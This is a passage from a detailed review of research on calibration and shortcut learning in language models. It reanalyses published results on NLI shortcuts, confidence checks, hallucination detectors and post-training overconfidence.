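or 75%. In a dataset where "not" is equally common with both labels, the first factor drops out, and the correct probability is only 25%. The model has weighed the rest of the text correctly and is still 75% confident in the less likely label, because the training data taught it to start from odds of nine to one.

Kina and Petersen tested a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Three quarters of the training images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for it. On test images where a drain no longer indicated whether the lung had collapsed, the classifier was overconfident about disease when a drain was present and underconfident when it was absent. Kina and Petersen didn't test language models, but their argument doesn't depend on the input being an image.

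### Fine-tuned classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar data

Early evidence on calibration was reassuring. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks: NLI, recognising paraphrases, and choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. They tested each model on held-out data from the same source and on a different dataset for the same task. In-distribution, the ECE was between 0.018 and 0.027. Out of distribution, it rose to between 0.036 and 0.126, which was usually still lower than for older models without pretraining. They concluded that pretrained models are calibrated in-distribution, and a survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still cites the paper for this conclusion.

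One of their results suggests that a fine-tuned model can become less confident on data it handles poorly. In the continuation task, BERT's accuracy fell from 79% on the original data to 34% on a harder version, while its ECE rose only to 0.126. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than the ECE, so BERT's average confidence on the harder version was at most 47% and must have dropped by something like 30 points.

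But Desai and Durrett didn't design their tests to make a known cue misleading. For NLI, they trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, and in both datasets crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to fit given labels. A model that predicts contradiction from "not" can do so on either dataset, so the modest rise in ECE is weak evidence that the models would stay well calibrated if the cue pointed to the wrong label.

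Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5, a model that produces its answers as text, and measured average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Both averages rose during fine-tuning. While accuracy was still improving, the ECE rose or fell depending on whether confidence or accuracy was growing faster. Once accuracy levelled off, confidence kept rising, and so did the ECE. Pretraining and larger model size, which other researchers had linked to better calibration, also raised confidence in wrong answers.

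The table gives their results for T5 after fine-tuning on MNLI. ANLI is another, more difficult NLI dataset.

| Test data | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 86.5% | 94.9% | 0.08 | 96.5% | 84.1% |
| HANS | 55.1% | 92.4% | 0.37 | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| ANLI | 31.3% | 85.6% | 0.54 | 83.8% | 86.4% |

Accuracy on HANS was 31 points lower than on MNLI, but average confidence was only 2.5 points lower. On HANS, confidence also hardly depended on whether the answer was right. It was less than 4 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones, compared with 12 points on MNLI.

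Chen and colleagues attribute low in-distribution ECEs to high accuracy combined with uniformly high confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time and assigns 95% confidence to every answer has an ECE of just 0.05. T5's results on MNLI come close to this pattern. Its ECE was 0.08 on MNLI, much lower than the 0.37 on HANS, but its wrong answers on MNLI still had an average confidence of 84%.

The HANS result is what one would expect from a model that relies on word overlap. The overlap is complete in every HANS pair, so such a model should be just as confident where the overlap is misleading. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because T5 was even more overconfident on ANLI, which wasn't built around word overlap. T5 was also slightly more confident on ANLI when it was wrong than when it was right. Part of the overconfidence on HANS is probably the general overconfidence that models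 show on unfamiliar text.

Separating the two would require comparing outputs with and without the cue, as Du and colleagues did for single examples. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites earlier work that suggests the cues themselves contribute. In that work, predictions based on keywords could be overconfident even on out-of-distribution text if it contained keywords from the training data.

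More recent models do much better on HANS. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested five decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each permitted answer without generating text. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, still shows the older pattern. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, it was right 86% of the time and had an ECE of 0.037. On HANS, it was right 66% of the time with an average confidence of 88%, which gives an ECE of 0.213. Its errors were concentrated on pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken string of words or a complete clause from the premise but doesn't follow from it.

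The four larger models (4 to 27 billion parameters) were right on 89% to 94% of the HANS pairs, with ECEs between 0.030 and 0.087. Most of this large improvement in ECE must come from better answers, since a model that is right 93% of the time can be very confident without being far off on average. HANS has been public since 2019, so these models may have seen similar sentences in training. The samples are also small, at 300 pairs per model and 150 for the largest. The 4-billion-parameter model made only about 20 errors, so its ECE of 0.030 shows very little about how confident it was in those.

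### The Reliability Paradox

Bihani and Rayz (2024) claim in *The Reliability Paradox* that models that appear better calibrated, with a lower ECE, tend to rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned ALBERT, BART, BERT, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, all pretrained models of roughly the same generation, on eight classification datasets. Four consist of tweets, which the models classified by emotion, sentiment, irony or hate speech. The others are SST-2 (film reviews), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), AG News (the topic of a news item) and TREC (the kind of answer a question requires).

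For each model and dataset, they report three numbers, averaged over five runs:

- The shortcut share is the percentage of predictions that a model bases on shortcut words. As Du and colleagues did, Bihani and Rayz check whether the three most influential words are in the top 5% by local mutual information (LMI), in their case for the predicted label. Judging by their examples, a single match is enough.
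- The trade-off ratio is the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, divided by the shortcut share. A high ratio is supposed to mean that the model performs well without much help from shortcuts.
- The third number is the ECE.

The CoLA results fit the claim. BERT has the highest shortcut share (66.7%) and the lowest ECE (0.11), while BART and DeBERTa have shares of 54% and the highest ECEs (0.22). The TREC results are the opposite. BERT again has the highest share (97.4%), but its ECE of 0.39 is by far the highest, and the other four models have ECEs between 0.02 and 0.11.

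The published figures allow the same check on the other datasets. If the claim were right, models with a larger shortcut share should have a lower ECE, and models with a higher trade-off ratio should have a higher ECE. The table gives the correlations across the five models.

| Dataset | ECE and shortcut share | ECE and trade-off ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoLA | −0.74 | +0.77 |
| SST-2 | −0.42 | +0.75 |
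| Sentiment | −0.31 | +0.28 |
| Irony | +0.21 | +0.91 |
| Emotion | +0.24 | −0.87 |
| Hate | +0.32 | −0.31 |
| TREC | +0.40 | −0.88 |
| AG News | none, as every ECE is 0.01 | none |

For the shortcut share, three correlations have the predicted sign and four have the opposite one. With only five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and none of the seven comes close. (RoBERTa has a share of exactly 84.52% on both SST-2 and TREC, which may be a copying error.)

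Bihani and Rayz also describe BERT and RoBERTa as better calibrated and more reliant on shortcuts than DeBERTa and BART, but the averages over all eight datasets don't support this. RoBERTa has the lowest average ECE of the five models, but its average share is 80.4%, lower than DeBERTa's 82.8%. BERT has the highest average share and BART the lowest, yet both have an average ECE of about 0.20.

The trade-off ratio does slightly better, with four correlations in the predicted direction and three against. But a model can have a low ratio either because it uses many shortcuts or because it is inaccurate. On the Irony dataset, BERT and RoBERTa have the lowest ECEs and the lowest ratios, as the claim predicts, but BERT's low ratio is due to poor performance. Multiplying each ratio by the shortcut share recovers the F1 scores, which are only 39% for BERT and 34% for RoBERTa, compared with 58% to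 65% for the other three models. BERT also has the lowest shortcut share of all five models on this dataset.

### Are the measurements sound?

Some of the ECEs are suspicious. On SST-2, they are between 0.44 and 0.47, even though the F1 scores are between 90% and 95%. With two labels, the confidence in the chosen label can't be below 50%, so a model that is right about 93% of the time can reach an ECE of 0.45 only if its confidence is close to 50% on nearly all its correct answers. Fine-tuned models are normally more confident than that. For example, the T5 model of Chen and colleagues had an average confidence of 96% on a similar task, classifying Amazon reviews.

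One possible explanation is that the calculation used the probability of the positive label instead of the predicted one. Suppose a model is right 93% of the time, half of the reviews are negative, and the model gives those a 2% probability of being positive. For that half, the calculation would record a confidence of 2% and an accuracy of 93%, a gap of 0.91. For the other half, the gap would be about 0.05. The average is 0.48, close to what Bihani and Rayz report. It is unclear from the paper whether this happened. If it did, the ECEs for all four two-label datasets are wrong, including the one for CoLA, where the evidence for the claim is strongest.

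The shortcut share is also flawed, because it doesn't separate good evidence from bad. In "This is awesome!", Bihani and Rayz count both "awesome" and the exclamation mark as shortcuts for a positive label. They note that a rule about "awesome" generalises better than one about punctuation, but both raise the share equally. In TREC, the question word is often excellent evidence for the kind of answer, and in AG News, "Minister" is fair evidence for world news. A model could use these words exactly as a careful reader would and still have a share above 90%.

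They also treat 50% as the chance level and find every model above it on every dataset. But the chance level depends on how common the listed words are, as it did for the figures of Du and colleagues. If the list covers 30% of the words in a text, random picks would give a share of 66%, so the shares of 51% to 67% on CoLA may show no preference for shortcut words.

Bihani and Rayz give examples of errors that a cue seems to have caused. One model labelled the TREC question "What do bats eat?" as asking for a description, although the answer is a thing. In another example, a model classified a news item about the United States seeking better ties with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business instead of world news, apparently because of the word "oil". These are plausible cases of shortcut learning, but confirming them would require changing the suspected word and seeing whether the answer changes.

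They also compare DeBERTa's results on TREC and AG News. Its F1 score is about 94% on TREC and 95% on AG News, and its ECE is low on both (0.03 and 0.01). But it is underconfident in many of its correct answers on TREC, while on AG News its confidence matches its accuracy. The ECE formula counts the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin in either direction, so their claim that ECE doesn't penalise underconfident correct answers is not quite right. But a single ECE value doesn't show the direction of the gap or which words the model used.

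So the data offer little support for the paradox that better calibration goes with more shortcuts. Still, a low ECE doesn't show that a model's decision rule is sound. All five models have an ECE of 0.01 on AG News, and this figure would be the same whether they treated "oil" as one clue among many or as decisive, as long as the few resulting errors were as rare as their confidence implied. Delaunay's smallest model shows the problem more clearly, because HANS tests its rule on cases where word overlap misleads. Its ECE was 0.037 on e-SNLI and 0.213 on HANS, so checking its calibration only on e-SNLI would have given no warning of the higher figure.

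## Can a confidence check catch shortcut errors?

A common safeguard for a deployed model is to accept its confident answers and withhold the others or pass them to a person. Researchers call this selective classification. It works only if wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones, though the probabilities don't have to be calibrated because developers can adjust the threshold. A cue that is equally common in the inputs the model gets right and the inputs it gets wrong can remove that difference in confidence.

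Suppose a classifier answers 1,000 questions. In 800 of them, it follows a surface cue with 90% confidence and is right 720 times. The other 200 have no cue, and it answers them with 60% confidence and is right 120 times. The model is perfectly calibrated, since its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. If its developers withhold every answer below 80% confidence, accuracy on the rest rises from 84% to 90%, but this removes only the 80 ordinary errors and leaves all 80 shortcut errors. A threshold above 90% would remove the shortcut errors too, but it would withhold every answer.

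Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found a milder version of this problem in BERT. They fine-tuned it on MNLI and divided the test pairs into six groups, by label and by whether a negation word was present. Withholding the least confident half of all answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The error rate fell by less than a third in the worst group, compared with nearly four fifths in the next-worst. On CivilComments, where the cue was a mention of Christianity, accuracy in the worst group rose at some confidence thresholds and fell at others.

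BERT made a disproportionate number of confident errors in the worst group. That group may contain harder examples, but a useful confidence score should be low on hard examples. Jones and colleagues also compared the check with a hypothetical one that withholds the same numbers of right and wrong answers without regard to group. The real check did worse than the hypothetical one for the worst group.

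### Twenty thousand invented people

Classifiers choose from a few labels, but people mostly ask chat models for facts. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. They tested confidence checks on factual questions by planting a cue whose strength they could adjust.

The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They linked each surname to particular attribute values. With probability ρ, a person's attribute took the value linked to their surname; otherwise it was drawn at random from all possible values. The surname therefore doesn't help predict the attributes at ρ = 0, but predicts each one correctly about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9.

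They trained small models of the GPT-2 type from scratch on 50 differently worded descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about the first 5,000. To test detection, they took 2,000 people from the training data and made up new people by changing their middle names. They asked for everyone's birthplace and checked whether various detectors could tell the answers about real entries from the answers about made-up ones:

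- Perplexity is exp(−average log p), where p is the probability the model gave each token of the text. It is high when the model found the text unlikely.
- Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. One detector used it directly and another computed it within a sliding window.
- An attention score summarises how similarly the model's attention heads treat the tokens.
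- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations to separate true answers from false ones.

Researchers usually measure such a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but all got worse as ρ rose, and most were poor at ρ = 0.9. Wang and colleagues plot these results as curves and give almost no exact values. In one variant, they tied the wording of a question, rather than surnames, to the attribute it asked about. Perplexity's AUROC was about 1.0 without this link and fell sharply as the link grew stronger. They also saw the decline in SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model they trained further on the invented people.

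A simple calculation shows why the task gets harder. With 100 possible cities, the best guess about an unknown person is right with probability

ρ + (1 − ρ)/100

The chance of guessing correctly about an unknown person is 1% at ρ = 0, 50.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 90.1% at ρ = 0.9. A well-trained model's confidence about unknown people should rise in the same way, towards its confidence about people it remembers. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model always had 90% confidence in its guesses and 99% in its memories, the AUROC would still be perfect. The decline in AUROC therefore means that the two sets of scores overlapped, so no threshold could have fully separated guesses from memories.

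The formula also points to a weakness in the experiment. The made-up people have no true birthplace, and Wang and colleagues count any answer about them as a hallucination. If these people came from the same population as the others, the surname would give the right city about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9, so 90% confidence would be appropriate. The experiment therefore shows that the detectors don't distinguish a remembered fact from a guess based on a strong cue, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to say when it doesn't know. Showing that the detectors also miss errors would require new people whose birthplaces contradict their surnames.

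### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to refuse questions it can't answer. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people to the fine-tuning data, always with the answer "I don't know". They tested the models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. The names in both groups followed the same distribution so that the names themselves wouldn't indicate when to refuse.

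As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer about known people. This happened at every size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and the larger models were no more robust. These results are also reported as curves. Larger models can remember more individuals, but this evidently didn't help them recognise which ones they had never seen.

One moderately sized model, analyzed more closely, almost never gave a false answer about the known people. Nearly all of its lost accuracy on them came from answering "I don't know" about facts in its training data. It refused some questions it could have answered and answered others it should have refused, which suggests that fine-tuning couldn't teach it to tell the two kinds of question apart reliably.

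Learning to refuse questions about one attribute also didn't make a model refuse questions about others. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" about birthplaces, for instance, was no more likely to say it about employers. Refusal examples made up a fixed 12% of the fine-tuning data, so covering all six attributes left fewer examples for each.

### Why memorising doesn't solve it

Wang and colleagues also make a theoretical argument using kernel regression, which predicts a new input's label from those of similar training inputs. They divide inputs into two regions. In the first, a strong pattern predicts the label (+1 or −1) correctly 99% of the time. In the second, labels are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely, so a model can only memorise them one by one. The model's output lies roughly between −1 and +1, and the output's distance from zero serves as the model's confidence.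 A good detector should find high confidence on training examples and low confidence on unseen ones.

They consider three kinds of model:

- A smoothed model learns the pattern and ignores individual exceptions. It is confident about unseen inputs in the first region and unsure even about its own training examples in the second.
- A model that treats only near-identical inputs as similar memorises every example and outputs zero everywhere else. Detection is then trivial, but the model has learned nothing it could apply to a new input.
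- A model can also memorise every example and still generalise well, which researchers call benign overfitting. This is the closest of the three to a large neural network. On unseen inputs in the first region, its confidence approaches 0.98, the average label there (0.99 − 0.01), as the training set grows.

Any threshold below 0.98 will therefore let the third model's guesses through. The ability to generalise from a pattern also makes a model confident about cases it hasn't seen. But the theorem applies to neural networks only in an idealised limit in which they are extremely wide. It also doesn't cover thresholds between 0.98 and 1, which could in principle separate memorised examples from guesses, though such a narrow gap would be hard to use in practice. As in the surname experiment, the confident guesses are right 99% of the time on data like the training data, and they cause frequent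 errors only when the pattern changes.

### Testing current models on SimpleQA

To see whether the problem occurs outside invented data, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Nobody knows ρ for real facts, so they used Wikipedia as a stand-in. They ran each question ten times, took the most common answer, and had a language model extract the people, places and other entities from the question and the answer. The strength of association was

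(articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

They sorted the questions into five groups by this number. The models' confidence rose with the strength of association, both in their self-ratings from 1 to 5 and in the share of the ten runs that gave the most common answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger associations make a model more confident "even when its answers are incorrect".

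The confidence plots don't establish this, because they average the models' responses in each group, with no stated split between right and wrong ones. Strongly associated answers are probably right more often. If so, average confidence should rise even in a perfectly calibrated model.

The detection results are more relevant because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones. AUROC fell steadily for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B as the association grew stronger, and most detectors did barely better than chance in the group with the strongest association. Wang and colleagues did not include GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 in this comparison because the interface they had for those models allowed them to use only self-ratings and repeated answers.

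The stand-in measures how closely a question and the model's answer are associated, but not whether the association is spurious. "France" and "Paris" appear together in many Wikipedia articles, and linking them is usually correct. Wikipedia is also only part of the models' training data, and questions with high overlap may differ from the others in other ways, such as how famous their subjects are.

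In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model answered "the Association for Computing Machinery" when asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one, so Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the general link between the profession and the association. But Adve's name also overlaps more with the wrong answer (0.0006, compared with 0.0002). Deleting "computer scientist" from the question would have been a simple test of their explanation.

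### What internal states reveal

Some researchers had hoped to use a model's internal activations to detect errors that its output probabilities don't reveal. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) reported that these activations differ between correct and hallucinated answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that the difference mostly reflects whether the model is drawing on associations it learned about the subject, whether or not the answer is correct. If "Barack Obama" often appears near "Chicago" in the training data, that association can lead a model to answer correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there.

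Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the answer as an association error. The other errors depended less on the name, so they are closer to blind guesses. Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 association errors and 7,381 other errors.

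The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3.

| Detector | Blind guesses | Association errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probe of attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe of activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
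| Probe of activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The answer's probability was no better than chance at detecting association errors, and the best probe was only modestly useful. A single overall figure would have hidden this. Association errors are 16% of all errors here, and answer probability has an AUROC of 0.49 on them and 0.86 on the rest. Its AUROC on the natural mixture would therefore be about 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86, or 0.80, and a developer could easily conclude that it detects every kind of error fairly well.

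Refusal training also worked better on blind guesses than on association errors. After training to refuse blind guesses, Llama 3 refused 82% of new ones but only 28% of association errors. It wrongly refused correct answers at about the same rate, 29.5%. Training directly on association errors raised the refusal rate for those errors only to 33%.

This result follows partly from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classified errors as association errors if they depended on the name as strongly as correct answers do, so a detector based on attention to the name would inevitably have trouble distinguishing the two. Answer probability may have the same problem, because blocking the name probably changes a confident prediction more than a vague one. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge the problem for attention and point to other internal measurements that show the same similarity.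 They don't show that each association error comes from a particular misleading cue, which editing the prompt could show.

Association errors are more common for well-known people, making up 14% of answers about the most popular group and 1% of answers about the least popular. Extra caution about obscure people will therefore miss many of these errors.

### Overconfidence without a cue

Chat models can also be overconfident for reasons unrelated to a particular cue. Post-training is all the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised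 accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but raised ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. Using the chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points. The effect varied a lot between models. With the chat format, ECE rose from 6 to 42 points in Gemma 3 4B but only from 6 to 11 points in Llama 3.1 70B.

They then showed the post-trained models an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models gave the same answer 16 to 27 points more confidence when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, depending on how they were asked. When the answers appeared as the model's own reply, the total confidence across four mutually exclusive options, which should be 100%, was between 198% and 315%. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 8 to 22 points.

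In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pretrained models and their post-trained versions, and counted the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. Post-training multiplied these by 10 to 35. Right answers at that confidence level also increased, so the share of these confident answers that were wrong is a more useful measure. The paper's counts imply that this share was 3% to 4% in the pretrained models, about what one would expect from a 95% threshold, and 11% to 26% after post-training. Accuracy on these questions also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, which accounts for some of the increase.

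Scoring rules may encourage this. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

None of these three works varies a cue, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from shortcuts. If post-training raised the confidence of every answer without changing how the answers rank, developers could choose a higher threshold. But a shortcut can give wrong answers the same confidence as right ones, and then no threshold can separate them. Post-training may also make the ranking worse. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, had an AUROC of 0.78 in pretrained models and 0.51 in post-trained ones. They present this alongside a test that resampled only very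 confident errors, so the drop may overstate the effect on answers in general.

But post-training can't be the whole explanation, because Cheang and colleagues ran their detection tests on pretrained models without any chat training. For a fine-tuned classifier, the T5 results of Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the overlap cue itself raises confidence. T5's confidence in its wrong answers was about 4 points higher on HANS than on ANLI, and 6 points higher than on MNLI. This suggests that the cue added little to a confidence that was already far too high. Its effect could be larger, since other cues may have caused some of the errors on ANLI and MNLI.

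## Do large chat models still answer by surface patterns?

In 2024, widely used chat models still failed many tests of the kind that had exposed shortcuts in BERT. Yuan and colleagues gave eight models, among them GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and three sizes of Llama 2, a set of NLI tests named Shortcut Suite. It covers six cues. Three come from HANS: matching words (lexical overlap), strings of words (subsequence) and clauses (constituent). For the other three, the researchers edited 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs in ways meant to leave the label alone:

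- Negation: they added a clause such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis.
- Position: they added "and red is red" or a similar phrase five times at the start or end of one of the sentences.
- Style: they rewrote the premise in the style of the Bible.

They also prompted the models in four ways: asking for the label directly, showing three solved MNLI examples first, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and combining the examples with the reasoning. The table gives GPT-4's percent accuracy without examples. For the three HANS cues, it covers only the pairs where the cue misleads.

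| Test | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited MNLI pairs | 85.6 | 81.3 |
| Lexical overlap | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Subsequence | 73.5 | 61.3 |
| Constituent | 80.0 | 94.0 |
| Negation | 54.3 | 58.3 |
| Position | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| Style | 70.0 | 69.3 |

GPT-4 had no trouble with lexical overlap, while BERT got 16% of those examples right. The negation clause lowered GPT-4's accuracy the most. GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often on those pairs, as expected if it relied on negation words.

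But part of the drop probably has nothing to do with negation, because irrelevant text of any kind can lower a model's accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues put the "red is red" phrases at the end of the hypothesis, GPT-4 scored 71.2%. The averages suggest that this figure is for step-by-step prompts. If so, the phrases lowered accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 23 for the negation clause. The comparison is rough, since one edit adds five phrases and the other a single clause. One of the six negation clauses, "and history never change", isn't a necessary truth, so adding it could turn an entailment into a neutral pair.

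The models' stated confidence rarely fell below 60% and was often far above their accuracy. The gap was wider on the shortcut tests than on ordinary pairs. It would widen even if confidence stayed the same while accuracy fell, so it doesn't establish Yuan and colleagues' interpretation that the models were more confident in the shortcuts.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on misleading clauses from 80.0% to 94.0%. Its accuracy on the entailed pairs of the same type barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.0%, so it did get better at telling the two apart. But the same prompt lowered its accuracy on misleading strings of words from 73.5% to 61.3%.

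A higher score on misleading clauses does not always mean that a model is better at judging entailment. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 made one of the largest improvements in the study on these clauses, rising from 0.8% to 41.7% with a change of prompt. The same change lowered its score from 95.9% to 53.9% on the pairs where the clause does follow, so its average over both halves stayed at 48%. It no longer answered "entailment" for nearly every pair, but it was no better at recognising when that answer was right.

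A written chain of reasoning can also contain the shortcut. Gemini-Pro had to judge whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails "The professor recommended the bankers". It wrote that the second sentence merely repeats the first, and based its remaining steps on that mistake.

### Are larger models worse?

Yuan and colleagues claim that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless they reason step by step. Their main evidence comes from Llama 2. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, on the HANS pairs where the cue suggests the wrong answer.

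| Prompt | Cue | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | Lexical overlap | 40.0 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| Direct question | Subsequence | 46.4 | 6.0 | 53.8 |
| Direct question | Constituent | 25.4 | 0.8 | 34.9 |
| Three examples first | Lexical overlap | 75.3 | 48.5 | 3.6 |
| Three examples first | Subsequence | 59.5 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Three examples first | Constituent | 33.1 | 12.1 | 1.6 |

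Accuracy falls steadily with model size when the prompt includes three examples, but not when it includes none. Without examples, the middle-sized model is by far the worst on two of the cues, and the largest is the best on both.

Even the pattern with examples is weaker than it seems. The smallest model was right on 33.1% of the pairs with misleading clauses and on only 55.9% of the pairs where the clause does follow, so it answered "entailment" more often when that was wrong than when it was right. Averaged over both kinds of pair, all three model sizes scored between 44% and 57% on the subsequence and constituent cues, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The larger models made more uniform errors, but the smaller ones weren't really doing the task either. Only lexical overlap shows a clear loss of ability, with average accuracy falling from 71% and 73% in the two smaller models to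 52% in the largest.

Llama 3's results when prompted without examples give some support to the claim that larger models are more easily misled by surface patterns. The 70-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 8-billion-parameter model on misleading clauses (11.1% compared with 40.1%) and misleading strings (39.9% compared with 48.3%). But it was more accurate on misleading word overlap (96.8% compared with 89.2%) and on all the edited MNLI sets, so size doesn't seem to have a consistent effect.

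### Where does a chat model's cue come from?

With BERT, researchers knew which data the shortcut came from because they had fine-tuned the model on MNLI themselves. Yuan and colleagues only prompted finished models. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction could have learned this from ordinary text in pretraining, from NLI examples in post-training, or even from the prompt.

The prompt clearly affects accuracy. GPT-3.5 was right on 40.2% of the misleading clauses when asked directly, but on only 9.3% after seeing three solved MNLI pairs. With examples from the shortcut tests instead, its accuracy was 35.0%. Three examples are hardly enough to teach the model a statistical link between overlap and entailment, so they more likely triggered a tendency it already had.

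Some of the failures may not involve a cue. The small model ChatGLM3-6B, for example, was probably giving the same answer regardless of the sentences. After three examples, it got every misleading HANS pair wrong and every other HANS pair right. Total reliance on word overlap would produce the same result, but the model also scored only 35.6% on unedited MNLI, where answering "entailment" every time would score 33.3%.

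Researchers need to control the training data, or at least have access to it, to find the source of a cue. Two groups with such control or access have looked for cues in post-training.

### Sentence form as a cue for the subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether models learn to associate a sentence's grammatical form with a subject area. In their main example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but its words have the same parts of speech in the same order. The model may have learned to associate this form with geography. But it may just associate Paris strongly with France, so the example is weak evidence that the model relies on grammatical form.

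They therefore built a training set of 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, covering 17 relations such as country, occupation and genre. Each relation had its own sentence form, worded to be neutral. A fact about a country, for example, read "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, and tested whether each one could supply Y.

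The test used the training sentences and four variations of them: synonyms, antonyms, random words of the same parts of speech, and a paraphrase with a different structure. It then repeated all five with a sentence form borrowed from another subject area, so that a question about a country had the form used for genres. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percent accuracy with the usual form, and the second is the accuracy with the borrowed form.

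| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Random words | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

Using a borrowed sentence form cut accuracy on the training wording by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model was no more robust than the smallest. Swapping in antonyms hardly made a difference. The models evidently responded more to the form of a sentence than to whether it affirmed or denied a connection.

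It is harder to say that the models made a mistake. The neutral wording never stated which relation the sentence was about, so its form was the only clue to what kind of answer to give. If "X shares an established relationship with Y" always introduced a genre in training, a model has little reason to answer with a country when it sees that sentence again. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can tie a sentence's form to a subject, but in this dataset, using the form was close to the right thing to do.

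The random-word results are also evidence that the models didn't answer from grammatical form alone. Shaib and colleagues say that a model relying on form should do well on nonsense with the right parts of speech, but these models scored at most 24% on it, so they must also have used some of the actual words.

Shaib and colleagues then tested models that other developers had trained, using prompts from FlanV2, a collection of tasks in fixed sentence templates. For each item, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They replaced words with synonyms and measured accuracy again. When classifying tweets by sentiment, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

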